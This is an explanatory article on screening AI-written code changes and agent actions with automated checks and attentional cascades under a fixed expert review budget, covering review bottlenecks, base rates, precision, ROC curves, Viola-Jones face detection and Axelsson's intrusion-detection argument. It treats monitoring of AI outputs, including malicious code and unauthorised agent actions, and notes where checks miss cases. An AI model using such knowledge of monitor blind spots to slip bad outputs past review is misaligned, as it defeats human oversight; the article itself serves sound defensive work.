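# Screening AI-written code with attentional cascades: base rates, thresholds and a fixed review budget

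## Why can experts not read all the code that AI writes?

In code review, a second programmer reads a change to a program before it goes into use. The reviewer looks for mistakes, then approves the change or sends it back for correction. At most companies a change arrives as a *pull request*, a bundle of edits with a description. Meta calls much the same thing a *diff*.

When people wrote code by hand, reviewers could more or less keep up. With AI coding tools, code now arrives faster than people can judge it. The early tools, called assistants, suggest lines as a programmer types. The agents that followed take on whole tasks. They write, test and submit changes, and they also take other actions, such as running commands on a company's machines.

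### How far review has fallen behind

At Meta, the number of lines per change that a human merged into the company's code rose by 105.9% in a year, and changes per developer per month rose by 51%. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) attributes more than 80% of the increase to AI agents. If the two figures describe roughly the same body of changes, each developer now produces about three times as many lines as a year before (2.06 × 1.51 ≈ 3.1). Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

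Meta is only one company and has its own tools, but Chen and Stratton (2026) studied several hundred companies in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, using records from Jellyfish, which sells analytics on engineering teams' work. Firms adopted AI agents at different times, so the economists could compare the change at each adopting firm with the change at firms that had not yet adopted them. In the August 2026 version of the paper, they estimated that agents increased lines of code by 30% and pull requests by 23%, with no statistically significant increase in finished work.

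A November version, with data up to August 2026, covers 655 firms and finds larger effects. Woodruff (2026) reports in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* that lines of code rose by 44% and pull requests by 35.7%, while completed tasks rose by 13.7%, a borderline result. The time from submitting a change to getting approval rose by 56.1%. Changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer to pick them up, and the review itself took 58.5% longer. Woodruff points out that firms that pay for engineering analytics may be more disciplined than most, so the figures could differ elsewhere. Still, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) also found, in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, that large gains in writing code shrink at later human steps. In four app marketplaces, they found moderately more new apps and no increase in total use.

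LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Half said that pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI tools. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review and so benefits from the answer about review capacity, sponsored the survey (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...*). These are opinions and would carry little weight on their own, but they agree with the activity records.

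Overloaded reviewers can slow down or read less closely, and there is evidence of both. At the firms in the November data, comments per change rose by 38.6%, which suggests that reviewers kept reading with some care and let the queue grow. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern among 802 developers followed for 28 months at a software company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. The load per reviewer doubled, automated review overtook human review in coverage within months, and a growing share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without a comment. The share of changes that developers later reverted stayed flat.

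Hiring more reviewers is a slow way to add review capacity. In the November data, people who already knew the code carried out 82.8% of reviews. Woodruff concludes that capacity depends on how many people understand each part of a system, which a company cannot increase quickly. Capacity can still grow somewhat. Chen and Stratton estimate that the labour going into review rose by 43.4% after firms adopted agents, while the labour going into coding fell by 22.7%. But over a week or a month, the number of changes that experts can read properly is close to fixed.

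### The screening problem

AI systems produce a great many outputs, few of which are bad, and experts can examine only a fixed number of them. Automated checks, from simple rules to language models that read code, can run on every output, but they flag some good code and miss some bad code. One way to combine such checks is an *attentional cascade*, a design from 2001 for finding faces in images. A check that needs little computation runs on every candidate and discards most of them, and checks that need more computation run only on what remains. Whether this design also helps a small group of experts find rare bad code depends on quantities that a small example can illustrate.

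An *output* is one unit for screening, either a code change that an AI wrote or a single action by an AI agent. A *bad output* is one that a careful expert would want to stop. Researchers measure this in different ways. Some count changes that someone later reverts, while others count changes that cause an incident in the live service, malicious code or unauthorised actions, so figures for one measure do not carry over to another.

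Suppose that an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 10 are bad, and that an automated check examines all of them.

| | Bad outputs | Good outputs | All outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the check | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |
| Passed on to experts | 9 | about 50 | about 59 |
| Cleared | 1 | about 940 | about 941 |

The *base rate* is the share of all outputs that are bad, here 1%. The check is a *stage*, which either clears an output or passes it on to whatever comes next. A cascade has several stages in a row, and this example has one. The *recall* of the check is the share of bad outputs that it passes on, here 9 out of 10, or 90%. (Papers on face detection call this the detection rate.) The *false positive rate* is the share of good outputs that it passes on, here about 50 out of 990, or 5%. About 85% of the alarms in this example are wrong, even though the false positive rate is 5%,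 because that rate is a share of the good outputs and not of the alarms.

That last figure comes from *precision*, the share of passed-on outputs that are bad, which here is 9 out of 59, or about 15%. The *pass rate* is the share of all outputs that the check passes on, here about 5.9%. The *queue* holds the outputs that every automated stage has passed on and that are waiting for an expert, here 59.

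How much the check helps depends on the experts too. Their *review budget* is the number of outputs they can examine in a given period. With a budget of 30 reviews and no check, experts who picked outputs at random would come across 0.3 bad ones on average. If they spend the same 30 reviews on outputs from the queue, in no particular order, they come across about 4.6. The ratio of the two is the *lift*: how many times more bad outputs a review finds in the queue than in a random sample of all outputs. There is a short way to calculate it:

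lift = precision ÷ base rate = recall ÷ pass rate

Both versions give about 15 in the example. The second is useful because we can calculate it without knowing the precision, using only the share of bad outputs that the check keeps and the share of all outputs that it keeps.

Experts may not recognise a bad output when they read it. *Reviewer recall* is the share of bad outputs that an expert recognises when shown them. If it is two-thirds, the experts who see 4.6 bad outputs stop about three. With enough budget to read the entire queue, they would stop six of the original ten, because the check would miss one and the experts would overlook three.

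### Moving the threshold

Most automated checks give each output a score, and somebody has to choose the *threshold*, the score an output must reach to go to the next stage. The scores of good and bad outputs overlap. A harmless edit to a payment system can look as risky as a harmful one, and a harmful edit can look like routine tidying. Because of this overlap, no threshold separates the two groups perfectly, and lowering it to catch more bad outputs also sends more good ones to the next stage.

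Because the scores of good and bad outputs overlap, any threshold will miss some bad outputs, flag some good ones, or both. Suppose we raise the threshold of the check in the example and change nothing else, so that it flags 6 of the 10 bad outputs and 1% of the good ones. The experts' queue shrinks to 16 outputs and precision rises to 38%, but the check misses four bad outputs. At a much lower threshold, the same check might flag all ten bad outputs along with 30% of the good ones. The experts would then have 307 outputs to review, about 3% of them bad.

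A *receiver operating characteristic curve*, or ROC curve, shows all these settings at once. It plots recall on the vertical axis against the false positive rate on the horizontal axis, with one point for each threshold. The three settings above are the points (1%, 60%), (5%, 90%) and (30%, 100%). Lowering the threshold moves the point from the bottom left corner, where the check passes on nothing, to the top right, where it passes on everything. A check that assigned scores at random would pass on equal shares of good and bad outputs, so its curve would be the straight diagonal between those corners. A better check has a curve that bends closer to the top left corner.

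People often summarize the curve by the area under it, which is the probability that a randomly chosen bad output scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting half. A random check has an area of 0.5 and a perfect check has an area of 1. When almost every output is good, a false positive rate of 30% already flags more outputs than anyone can read, so only the far left of the curve is usable. Two checks with the same area can differ greatly there, so the area can be misleading when screening for rare events.

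The ROC curve also leaves out the base rate, the share of outputs that are bad. Recall is the share of bad outputs that are flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of good outputs that are flagged, so neither depends on how many outputs of each kind there are. We therefore also need the base rate to calculate precision or the length of the review queue from the curve.

Meta uses a machine-learning model called the Diff Risk Score to estimate how likely each change is to cause a production incident, a failure in the live service. Adams and colleagues illustrate the aim with a threshold that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Here "bad" means incident-causing, recall is 60%, the pass rate is 10%, and the lift is 6. If such changes are rare, nearly all the flagged changes are harmless, so the false positive rate is also close to 10% and the threshold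 is near the point (10%, 60%) on the curve. Reviewers who read only the flagged changes would miss 40% of those that cause incidents.

### Flagging and clearing

A company can use such a score to *flag* suspicious outputs, so that experts know where to look, or to *clear* low-risk outputs, so that experts don't need to look at them. Adams and colleagues describe Meta's move from flagging to clearing as a shift from using risk models for information to using them for action.

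The arithmetic is the same whether the check is used to choose what experts read or what they skip. Flagging the riskiest 10% of changes leaves the other 90% unflagged, and the table above describes both uses, with 59 outputs that experts should read and 941 that they may skip. The effect of the check depends on how much experts read before it was introduced. If they could never read more than a small sample, the one bad output that the check misses would most likely have gone unread anyway, and each bad output that it moves to the front of the line is a gain. If they used to read everything, somebody might have caught any bad output that the check now clears.

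That loss can be small. Experts with a reviewer recall of two-thirds would stop between six and seven bad outputs if they read all 1,000, and six if they read only the 59 in the queue. Skipping the other 941 reviews therefore lets through less than one extra bad output. One of the 941 cleared outputs is bad, a rate of about 0.1%, compared with 1% before screening. Whether that rate is tolerable depends on what the bad output does, since a security hole in the login system is more serious than a typo on a settings page.

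There is demand both for flagging risky changes and for clearing others without human review. In the LeadDev survey, 68% of respondents said that reviewers do not consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny, and flagging would show them. Commercial pressure favours clearing. Chen and Stratton simulated the five years to 2031, and in Woodruff's account of the November version, software output rises by 57.8% if review continues at its present pace and by 341.4% if it speeds up as fast as coding does. Meta's review funnel already merges qualifying changes without a human reading them, and the head of CodeRabbit told Kerner that most of his company's low-risk changes ship without human review.

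## How was the attentional cascade designed, and why did it work for faces?

In 2001, the computer scientists Paul Viola and Michael Jones built a program that found faces at 15 frames per second on an ordinary desktop computer. It was about as accurate as the best detectors of the time and roughly 15 times faster than the quickest of them. *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (Viola and Jones, 2001) describes the program's three parts: image features that need very little computation, a training method that picks a few useful features from a very large number, and the attentional cascade, which runs many small checks in sequence.

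The program scans the whole picture with a square window of 24 by 24 pixels, then enlarges the window by a quarter and scans again, continuing through about a dozen sizes. At each position and size, it decides whether the window holds a face. A typical picture yields about 50,000 windows and contains at most a few dozen faces. Video at 15 frames per second therefore requires 750,000 decisions a second, according to Viola and Jones in *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade*.

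Wu, Rehg and Mullin, in *Learning a Rare Event Detection Cascade by Direct Feature Selection*, treat face detection as the standard example of a rare event problem. A detector needs very high recall because there are few faces to find, and a false positive rate of around one in a million because it could wrongly flag so many other windows.

### Features that cost almost nothing

Each feature is a crude comparison of brightness between two, three or four rectangles in the window, calculated by subtracting the total brightness of some from that of the others. For example, a two-rectangle feature shows whether one strip of the window is darker than the strip next to it. A 24-by-24 window has only 576 pixels but about 160,000 such features, counting every size and position.

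Adding up the pixels in a large rectangle normally takes longer than adding up those in a small one. Viola and Jones avoided this with a table that they called the *integral image*. In one pass over the picture, the program stores at each point the sum of all the pixels above and to the left of it. The sum over any rectangle then follows from the table's values at the four corners:

sum = bottom right − top right − bottom left + top left

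A two-rectangle feature of any size takes six look-ups in the table, because the two rectangles share two corners. Most earlier detectors repeatedly shrank the picture and scanned each copy with a fixed-size window. Making a dozen copies took about 0.05 seconds on the hardware of the time. Viola and Jones (2004) report in *Robust Real-Time Face Detection*, the fullest account of the system, that their program completed the entire search in about 0.067 seconds.

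### Choosing features by boosting

Viola and Jones combined these features using AdaBoost, an algorithm that builds a strong classifier from many weak ones. Each weak classifier is a single feature with a threshold, and it classifies a window as a face if the difference in brightness falls on the right side of that threshold. The training windows are labelled as *positives*, which show a face, or *negatives*, which do not, and each has a weight. In each round, the algorithm picks the feature and threshold with the lowest weighted error, then reduces the weight of the windows they classified correctly, so that the mistakes count for more in the next round.

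A feature with weighted error ε gets a vote with weight log((1 − ε)/ε). An error of 10% gives a weight of about 2.2, and an error of 40% gives about 0.4. The finished classifier adds up the weights of the votes for "face" and compares the sum with a threshold, by default half the total weight of all the votes.

Each round of boosting adds exactly one feature, so boosting also selects features. Features chosen in early rounds had error rates between 10% and 30%, while those chosen in later rounds had error rates between 40% and 50%, little better than chance. A classifier with 200 features reached 95% recall with a false positive rate of 1 in 14,084. With 50,000 windows per picture, that meant three or four false alarms in each one. The classifier also took 0.7 seconds per picture, and adding features to make it more accurate would have made it slower.

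### A first stage with two features

Most windows do not need 200 features. The first two that AdaBoost picked use the fact that the eyes are usually darker than the cheeks and the bridge of the nose. A classifier with only these two features is a poor face detector. But when Viola and Jones lowered its threshold until it passed every face in a validation set (labelled examples kept apart for checking), it still rejected half of the non-faces (60% in the 2001 paper). The check takes about 60 processor instructions.

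A window that passes goes on to a stage with more features, whose threshold is also low enough to pass almost every face, and so on. The program drops a window as soon as one stage rejects it. In the 2004 detector, the second stage has ten features and rejects 80% of non-faces, the next two have 25 features each, and the three after that have 50 each. A real face goes through all 38 stages, which is slow, but there are so few faces that this hardly affects the total running time.

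Later stages of a cascade can reject a non-face that an earlier stage passed, but they cannot recover a face that an earlier stage rejected. Each stage therefore needs nearly perfect recall, and can have a false positive rate that would be far too high for a classifier working alone.

### How the rates combine

Suppose that a cascade has n stages, and write r for the recall of a stage and f for its false positive rate. Then

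overall recall = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

overall false positive rate = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ

Viola and Jones give an example with ten stages. If each stage passes 99% of the faces and 30% of the non-faces that reach it, the whole cascade passes about 90% of faces (0.99¹⁰) and about 6 in a million non-faces (0.30¹⁰). Wu and colleagues use 20 stages, each with a recall of 99.9% and a false positive rate of 50%, which gives an overall recall of 98% and a false positive rate of about one in a million.

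Small losses of recall also multiply across stages. Ten stages that each pass 95% of the faces they receive would together keep only about 60% of them.

The cost follows from the pass rates. Write c for the number of features in a stage and p for its pass rate. Every window incurs the cost of the first stage, only the windows that pass it incur the cost of the second, and so on:

average cost = c₁ + p₁c₂ + p₁p₂c₃ + …

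Nearly all windows in the early stages are non-faces, so the pass rate there is almost equal to the false positive rate. If we use the rounded figures for the 2004 detector and take the second stage's 80% rejection rate as a share of the non-faces that reach it, the first three stages use an average of 2 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 25 = 9.5 features per window. On the test pictures, the whole cascade used an average of only 8 of its 6,060 features per window, so the early stages must have rejected more of those windows than the rounded figures imply. Later stages add little to the average, however many features they have, because hardly any windows reach them.

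### Rates among survivors

Every rate in these products is a rate among survivors. The third stage's recall, for example, is the share of faces that it passes out of those that have already passed the first two. Wang (2014), in *An Analysis of the Viola-Jones Face Detection Algorithm*, derives the products from the definition of conditional probability. For two stages and a window that holds a face,

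P(passes both) = P(passes stage 1) × P(passes stage 2, given that it passed stage 1)

and each further stage adds one more factor of the same kind. With the rates defined in this way, the formula always holds. If somebody instead measures each stage separately on all inputs and multiplies the results, the answer is right only when the stages make independent errors, which is the condition that Wu and colleagues attach to the formula.

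Checks that rely on similar evidence tend to make the same mistakes, so multiplying their separately measured rates can make a cascade look much better at rejecting non-faces than it is. Suppose two checks each pass 10% of non-faces when tested separately. Together they pass 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if both wrongly pass the same windows, in which case the second check rejects nothing further. Multiplying can also slightly understate recall. Two checks that each pass 90% of faces will together pass 81% if their misses are independent, but 90% if they miss the same faces.

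Windows that survive the earlier stages are harder to classify than ordinary ones, because the easy ones have already been removed. At the same recall, a later stage therefore has a higher false positive rate. In an extreme case, Wu and colleagues had to stop building their version of the Viola–Jones cascade after 28 stages, because with 200 features and a recall of 99.9%, AdaBoost produced a stage that passed more than 97% of the non-faces reaching it. Adding several hundred more features made no difference.

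Viola and Jones trained three complete detectors on different initial negative examples and kept only the detections on which at least two agreed. With 10 false alarms over the whole test set, voting raised recall from 76.1% for the single detector to 81.1%. With 167 false alarms, it made practically no difference (93.9% versus 93.7%). They attributed the modest improvement to correlation between the detectors' errors.

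### Training each stage on the mistakes of the last

Since later stages have to deal only with survivors, Viola and Jones trained them on survivors too. The designer first chooses a minimum recall and a maximum false positive rate for each stage, and a target false positive rate for the whole cascade. The training then runs in a loop:

1. Add a feature to the current stage with AdaBoost.
2. Lower the stage's threshold until its recall on the validation set reaches the minimum.
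3. Measure the false positive rate at that threshold. If it is too high, go back and add another feature.
4. When the stage meets both targets, run the cascade built so far over pictures that contain no faces. Every window that it passes is a false positive, and these windows become the negatives for training the next stage.
5. Stop when the whole cascade meets its target.

Viola and Jones used the same positives for every stage: 4,916 faces from pictures on the web. The negatives came from about 9,500 pictures without faces, which contain some 350 million windows. From these windows they collected up to 6,000 false positives for each stage.

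This procedure gives the later stages far better training data than a single large classifier could have. It was feasible to train one classifier on perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 negatives, most of them easy. The last stages of a cascade also train on about 10,000 negatives, but the earlier stages have in effect selected them from hundreds of millions of windows.

False positives to train on become scarcer as the cascade improves. A cascade that passes one non-face in a million would find only about 350 false positives in 350 million windows. Wang's 31-stage reimplementation took about 24 hours to train, largely because the program had to search more and more pictures to find 2,000 false positives for each new stage. Wu and colleagues had nearly 2.3 billion non-face windows and stopped training their own cascades only when they had used up all of these windows.

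### What the cascade achieved

Viola and Jones tested the detector on a standard set of 130 pictures with 507 faces. The program scanned 75,081,800 windows, about 148,000 for every face, and used an average of 270 processor instructions per window. More than 1 in 148,000 windows would count as a correct detection, because several overlapping windows can fit the same face. Zhang and Viola put the number at tens per face in *Multiple-Instance Pruning For Learning Efficient Cascade Detectors*.

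The table gives the recall that Viola and Jones report for different numbers of false alarms over the whole test set. The number of faces found and the precision follow from those figures.

| False alarms | Recall | Faces found | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76.1% | 386 | 97% |
| 50 | 91.4% | 463 | 90% |
| 95 | 92.9% | 471 | 83% |
| 167 | 93.9% | 476 | 74% |
| 422 | 94.1% | 477 | 53% |

With 50 false alarms in 75 million windows, the false positive rate is about 1 in 1.5 million, and nine out of ten detections are real faces despite the low base rate. To move along the ROC curve, Viola and Jones lowered the threshold of the last stage, and when that had no further effect, they removed the stage and lowered the threshold of the one before. At the bottom of the table, this raised the number of false alarms from 167 to 422 but found only one more face. Earlier stages had presumably rejected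 most of the 30 faces still missing.

The cascade was about 600 times faster than a detector Henry Schneiderman and Takeo Kanade built in the same period, but less accurate. At 65 false alarms, the cascade found 92.0% of the faces and their detector found 94.4%.

To test the effect of the cascade structure itself, Viola and Jones compared a single 200-feature classifier with a cascade of ten 20-feature stages. The two were about equally accurate, and the cascade was nearly 10 times faster. Ten times is the most this design could gain, because every window requires evaluating at least 20 of the 200 features. On this evidence, splitting a check into stages saves computation but does not improve accuracy. The single classifier also benefited from the cascade, because Viola and Jones trained it on all the examples they had used for the ten stages. They note that choosing a good set of negatives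 for it might otherwise have been difficult.

### Making a missed face cost more

AdaBoost treats a missed face and a false alarm as equally bad, but a cascade stage must pass nearly every face. In the original method, Viola and Jones corrected for this by lowering the threshold after AdaBoost had already chosen its features with both errors weighted equally. In their paper on *asymmetric boosting*, they changed the training itself so that a missed face counts k times as much as a false alarm.

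Viola and Jones spread the extra weight for faces over the whole training, so that it influences the choice of every feature. They had found that giving faces k times as much weight as non-faces only at the start was just somewhat effective. According to their explanation, the first feature absorbs the whole effect, AdaBoost rebalances the weights, and the remaining rounds treat missed faces and false alarms alike. With k = 16 and four rounds, for example, they would double the weight of faces relative to non-faces before each round, which gives the same product as multiplying it by 16 before the first.

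In classifiers with four features and a recall of 99%, this cut the false positive rate by about 20%. In complete cascades with a recall of 91%, it halved the number of false positives. Viola and Jones warn that comparing complete cascades is risky, since each collects its own negatives during training, so the two learn from different data.

Two later papers dispute the explanation. *Untangling AdaBoost-based Cost-Sensitive Classification. Part I* (2015) argues that asymmetry should be judged by the combined vote of all the features, not by each feature separately. By that standard, the initial weights do carry through. *Shedding Light on the Asymmetric Learning Capability of AdaBoost* (2015) adds that the simpler method of setting the weights only at the start leaves the number of rounds open, whereas Viola and Jones have to fix it in advance. It also calls the effect asymptotic, meaning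 that it emerges over many rounds. The early stages of a cascade have very few rounds, so the theory may be right even if the measured improvement is real.

Training can put too much weight on missed faces. In a longer version of their paper, Wu and colleagues trained cascades that weighted a missed face 2, 5, 10 or 25 times as heavily as a false alarm, and the higher ratios generally gave better ROC curves. At a ratio of 100, however, training produced stages with perfect recall and a false positive rate above 99%. Such a stage removes almost nothing, so the next one trains on nearly the same examples and performs just as badly.

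### Why nobody could optimise the whole design

The designer of a cascade has to choose the number of stages, the number of features in each stage, and the threshold for each stage. Ideally these choices would minimise the average computation for a given overall recall and false positive rate. Viola and Jones called finding this optimum "a tremendously difficult problem".

This is because even a slight change to the first threshold changes which windows survive, so every later stage needs new negatives and has to be retrained. Training the full detector took weeks on a single machine, or about a day once Viola and Jones had spread the work over several, so they could try only a handful of designs. It is also hard to predict how low a false positive rate a late stage can reach. Viola and Jones set the sizes of the first seven stages partly by hand, and they reported that the exact number and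 size of the stages were not critical to performance.

More than a decade later, the usual design had 20 stages, each with a recall of 99.5% and a false positive rate of 50%. Saberian and Vasconcelos (2014), in *Boosting Algorithms for Detector Cascade Learning*, remark that there is nothing special about these values. When a late stage cannot meet its target, the designer has to rebuild earlier ones, often several times. Most attempts to optimise a whole cascade relied on assumptions such as independence between stages, which do not hold in practice. Saberian and Vasconcelos's algorithm minimises classification error plus a penalty for average computation, and determines during training when to begin a new stage. In their experiments on faces and pedestrians, the resulting cascades were faster and more accurate than earlier ones.

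### Faster training for rare events

AdaBoost changes the weights of the examples in every round, so it has to retrain every weak classifier each time it adds a feature. To shorten training, Wu and colleagues trained each weak classifier only once per stage and stored its outputs for all the examples in a large table. Their program then chooses features directly to meet the stage's goals. While recall is below the target, it adds the feature that raises recall most. Once recall is high enough, it adds the feature that lowers the false positive rate most.

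One training pass over all the weak classifiers took about 10 minutes. The Viola–Jones method needs one pass per feature, so a cascade with 32 stages and 4,297 features would take about 30 days to train. The new method, from Wu and colleagues, needs roughly two passes per stage, or about 11 hours. They found no visible difference in accuracy between it and their own version of the Viola–Jones cascade.

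They concluded that the original detector succeeded mainly because of its cascade structure and rich set of features, rather than boosting. In the longer version of the paper, using every tenth feature in the list worked about as well as using the full set. They also suggested using cascades to detect other rare events, such as a network attack of a few packets among tens of millions.

Choosing targets for each stage remained a problem even after training became faster. The best recall and false-positive rates that a stage can achieve get worse with depth, so training to rigid targets may never finish. Wu and colleagues allowed up to 201 features per stage, then relaxed the targets until the stage could meet them, loosening the false-positive target faster than the recall target.

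### One running score instead of separate stages

In the original cascade, each stage scores a window from zero, so a window that barely passed the previous stage is treated the same as one that passed easily. Bourdev and Brandt (2005), in *Robust Object Detection via Soft Cascade*, removed the boundaries between stages. A *soft cascade* is a single long classifier that adds up the votes of its features one by one. After each feature, the program compares the running total with a threshold set for that point and rejects the window if the total is too low. A strong early score can therefore make up for a weak result later.

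This design separates training the classifier from setting its thresholds, so Bourdev and Brandt could train once and then calibrate the detector for a given recall, false positive rate or speed. They set the thresholds by deciding in advance how many faces the detector could wrongly reject at each point, following an exponential curve. Zhang and Viola object that the choice of curve is arbitrary. In the results they compare, a soft cascade with very good accuracy used an average of 37.1 features per window, and a faster version that used 25 was markedly less accurate.

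### WaldBoost and the sequential test

Šochman and Matas (2005), in *WaldBoost*, took their thresholds from statistics. The *sequential probability ratio test*, which Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War, takes measurements one at a time and decides after each whether to stop. For faces, it uses the ratio

L = probability of the measurements so far if the window is a non-face ÷ their probability if it is a face

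The designer chooses α, the share of faces that the test may reject, and β, the share of non-faces that it may accept. The rule has two boundaries:

- If L ≥ (1 − β)/α, stop and declare a non-face.
- If L ≤ β/(1 − α), stop and declare a face.
- If L lies between the two, take another measurement.

With α = 1% and β = 5%, the test rejects a window once the measurements are 95 times as likely for a non-face as for a face, and accepts it once they are about 20 times as likely for a face as for a non-face. When the measurements are independent, no other test with the same error rates needs fewer measurements on average.

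For face detection, Šochman and Matas set β to zero. The lower boundary then becomes zero, which the ratio never reaches, so the program can stop early only to reject a window. The upper boundary becomes 1/α. If the designer accepts losing 1% of faces, the program rejects a window once its measurements are at least 100 times as likely for a non-face as for a face. This keeps the losses within the limit because the probabilities of all the results that lead to rejection add up to at most 1 for non-faces, and therefore to at most 1/100 for faces. Faces must go through every measurement to be accepted, but they are too rare to slow the program down much. The original cascade can also stop early only to reject a window.

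Features of the same window are not independent, and nobody knows the exact probabilities. WaldBoost therefore applies a threshold to AdaBoost's running score instead of using the full set of measurements. Zhang and Viola point out that this requires estimating distributions from data. Errors in those estimates can lower recall on new pictures, and the first few thresholds are the most vulnerable. In the results they list, WaldBoost used only 13.9 features per window, but its recall was measurably lower than their own detector's.

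### Giving up early on faces that would fail anyway

Viola later criticised his own method in work with Zhang. They write that the original cascade was designed to keep every face at each stage, and to give up faces one at a time only when necessary. They argue that no earlier approach had a good way of choosing which faces to give up. Their solution starts from the complete classifier, whose final threshold will reject some faces anyway, for example because they are blurred or wrongly labelled. Running those faces through hundreds of features before rejecting them wastes computation.

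They therefore set each early threshold just low enough to keep the faces that the complete classifier accepts. This guarantees that the detector still finds the same faces in the training data, but the guarantee doesn't extend to new data. Because windows overlap, keeping only one good window for each face further reduces computation. At 94.6% recall and 51 false alarms on a slightly reduced version of the standard test set, the basic method used 35.8 features per window, and the version that keeps one window per face used 16.1.

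The original cascade used about 10 features per window in the same comparison, so it was still competitive on speed after six years of further research. However, it reached that speed at a lower recall and only after a good deal of manual tuning.

### The conditions behind the success

The cascade worked for faces under four conditions, which code may or may not meet.

Two brightness comparisons, which took little computation, were enough to reject half of all non-faces and keep practically every face. This held for faces like those in the training set, which looked straight at the camera. The detector became unreliable when a head tilted more than about 15 degrees or turned more than about 45 degrees to the side. It usually failed when something covered the eyes, but usually succeeded when something covered only the mouth. A detector with recall near 100% on a validation set can therefore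 still miss almost every case of a particular kind.

Labelled faces were plentiful because people can recognise a face at a glance and label it by drawing a box around it. With thousands of examples, Viola and Jones could also measure each stage's recall well enough to tell 99% from 95%. Over ten stages, those rates compound to an overall recall of about 90% and 60% respectively.

New negative examples were practically unlimited. A single picture without faces supplied about 37,000 of them, and nobody had to label them one by one. When a stage needed harder examples, the program could search more pictures.

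Finally, nobody had to investigate false alarms, which only put extra boxes on a picture. Viola and Jones could choose their thresholds by weighing recall against false alarms and computing time, without considering how many surviving windows a person could review in a day. Their formula for computation counts features and doesn't include human review time.

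## How rare is bad AI-written code, and what does rarity do to an alarm?

In code review, unlike in face detection, every false alarm takes up an expert's time, so the share of alarms that are real matters. This share, called precision, depends heavily on the base rate.

### From base rate to precision

Write b for the base rate, r for the recall of a check and f for its false positive rate. Of all outputs, a share b × r are bad and set off the alarm, and a share (1 − b) × f are good and set it off anyway. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

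precision = b × r ÷ (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

This is an example of *Bayes' rule*, which here converts the probability that a bad output sets off the alarm into the probability that an alarm comes from a bad output. The table shows the result for the earlier example's check, which has 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate.

| Base rate | Precision | False alarms per bad output caught | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
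| 10% | 67% | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| 1% | 15% | 5.5 | 15 |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 55.5 | 18 |
| 0.01% | 0.18% | 555.5 | 18 |

Every row uses the same check. Its lift rises slightly as bad outputs get rarer, towards a ceiling of r ÷ f, which is 18. But multiplying a tiny probability by 18 still gives a small one, so at a base rate of 0.01% the experts would see more than 500 good outputs for each bad one.

By Bayes' rule, a flag from a check multiplies the odds that an output is bad by r ÷ f, which is 18 here. At a base rate of 1%, the odds are 1 to 99 before the check and 18 to 99 after it, which is the 15% in the table. A second check with the same rates, run on the flagged outputs, would raise the odds to 324 to 99, or 77%. This makes cascades attractive for rare events, but flagged outputs are harder to tell apart, so a second check will seldom do as well as the first. At a base rate of 0.01%, even two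 checks with these rates reach a precision of only about 3%.

For rare events, the false positive rate matters most for precision. Suppose the base rate is 0.1% and a check has 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate, which gives a precision of 1.8%. Raising recall to 100% lifts precision to 2.0%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% lifts it to 47%. The two rates have equal weight in the ratio r ÷ f, and halving this check's recall would roughly halve its precision. But recall can't exceed 100%, so a check with good recall has little room to improve it, while its false positive rate may have room to fall a hundredfold. As a rule of thumb, half the alarms are real when the false positive rate is about as low as the base rate. Recall still determines how many bad outputs get through.

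### Axelsson's argument about intrusion detection

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) brought this argument into computer security. Intrusion detection systems search computer activity logs for signs of an attack. Axelsson argued that these systems were limited by their false alarm rate, not their ability to recognise attacks.

He began with a standard medical example. A test gives the right answer for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, and 1 person in 10,000 has the disease. Somebody who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick. Most people guess much higher because they ignore how rare the disease is, a mistake called the *base-rate fallacy*.

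For the security version, he imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations that produces 1,000,000 log records a day. The site is attacked twice a day, and each attack leaves traces in ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000 records. If we treat every ten records as one event, the site has 100,000 events a day.

- With perfect recall and a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, there is about one false alarm a day, and 66% of alarms are real.
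- With the same false positive rate and a more realistic recall of 70%, 58% are real.
- With a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, there are 100 false alarms a day, and about 2% of alarms are real even if recall is perfect.

The site's one security officer could perhaps look into 100 alarms, but Axelsson thought nobody would care about them by then. He knew of no experiments with security staff, so in the journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), he drew on research about operators of power stations, paper mills and large ships. It suggested that most would no longer trust an alarm that was wrong half the time. He also compared his requirement with published tests of detectors. Several detectors had false positive rates 10 to 1,000 times too high, but a few of the best came close to meeting it.

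Axelsson acknowledged that his base rate was a guess. His conclusion holds as long as attacks are very rare, but the precision figures depend on the exact rate. Applying the same reasoning to code requires a measured rate.

### "Bad" has no single base rate

Measured rates for code run from about 0.2% to more than 40%, largely because researchers count different things.

One approach is to count changes that later needed a fix. At the company that He and colleagues studied, 45.5% of merged pull requests were followed within seven days by a bug-fix pull request from the same author in the same repository. But 58% were followed by a pull request for a new feature from the same author, so the measure mostly reflects how busy people are and is weak evidence about defects. Changes with an AI label preceded more fixes but also more new features, and He and colleagues found no significant difference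 after subtracting one effect from the other.

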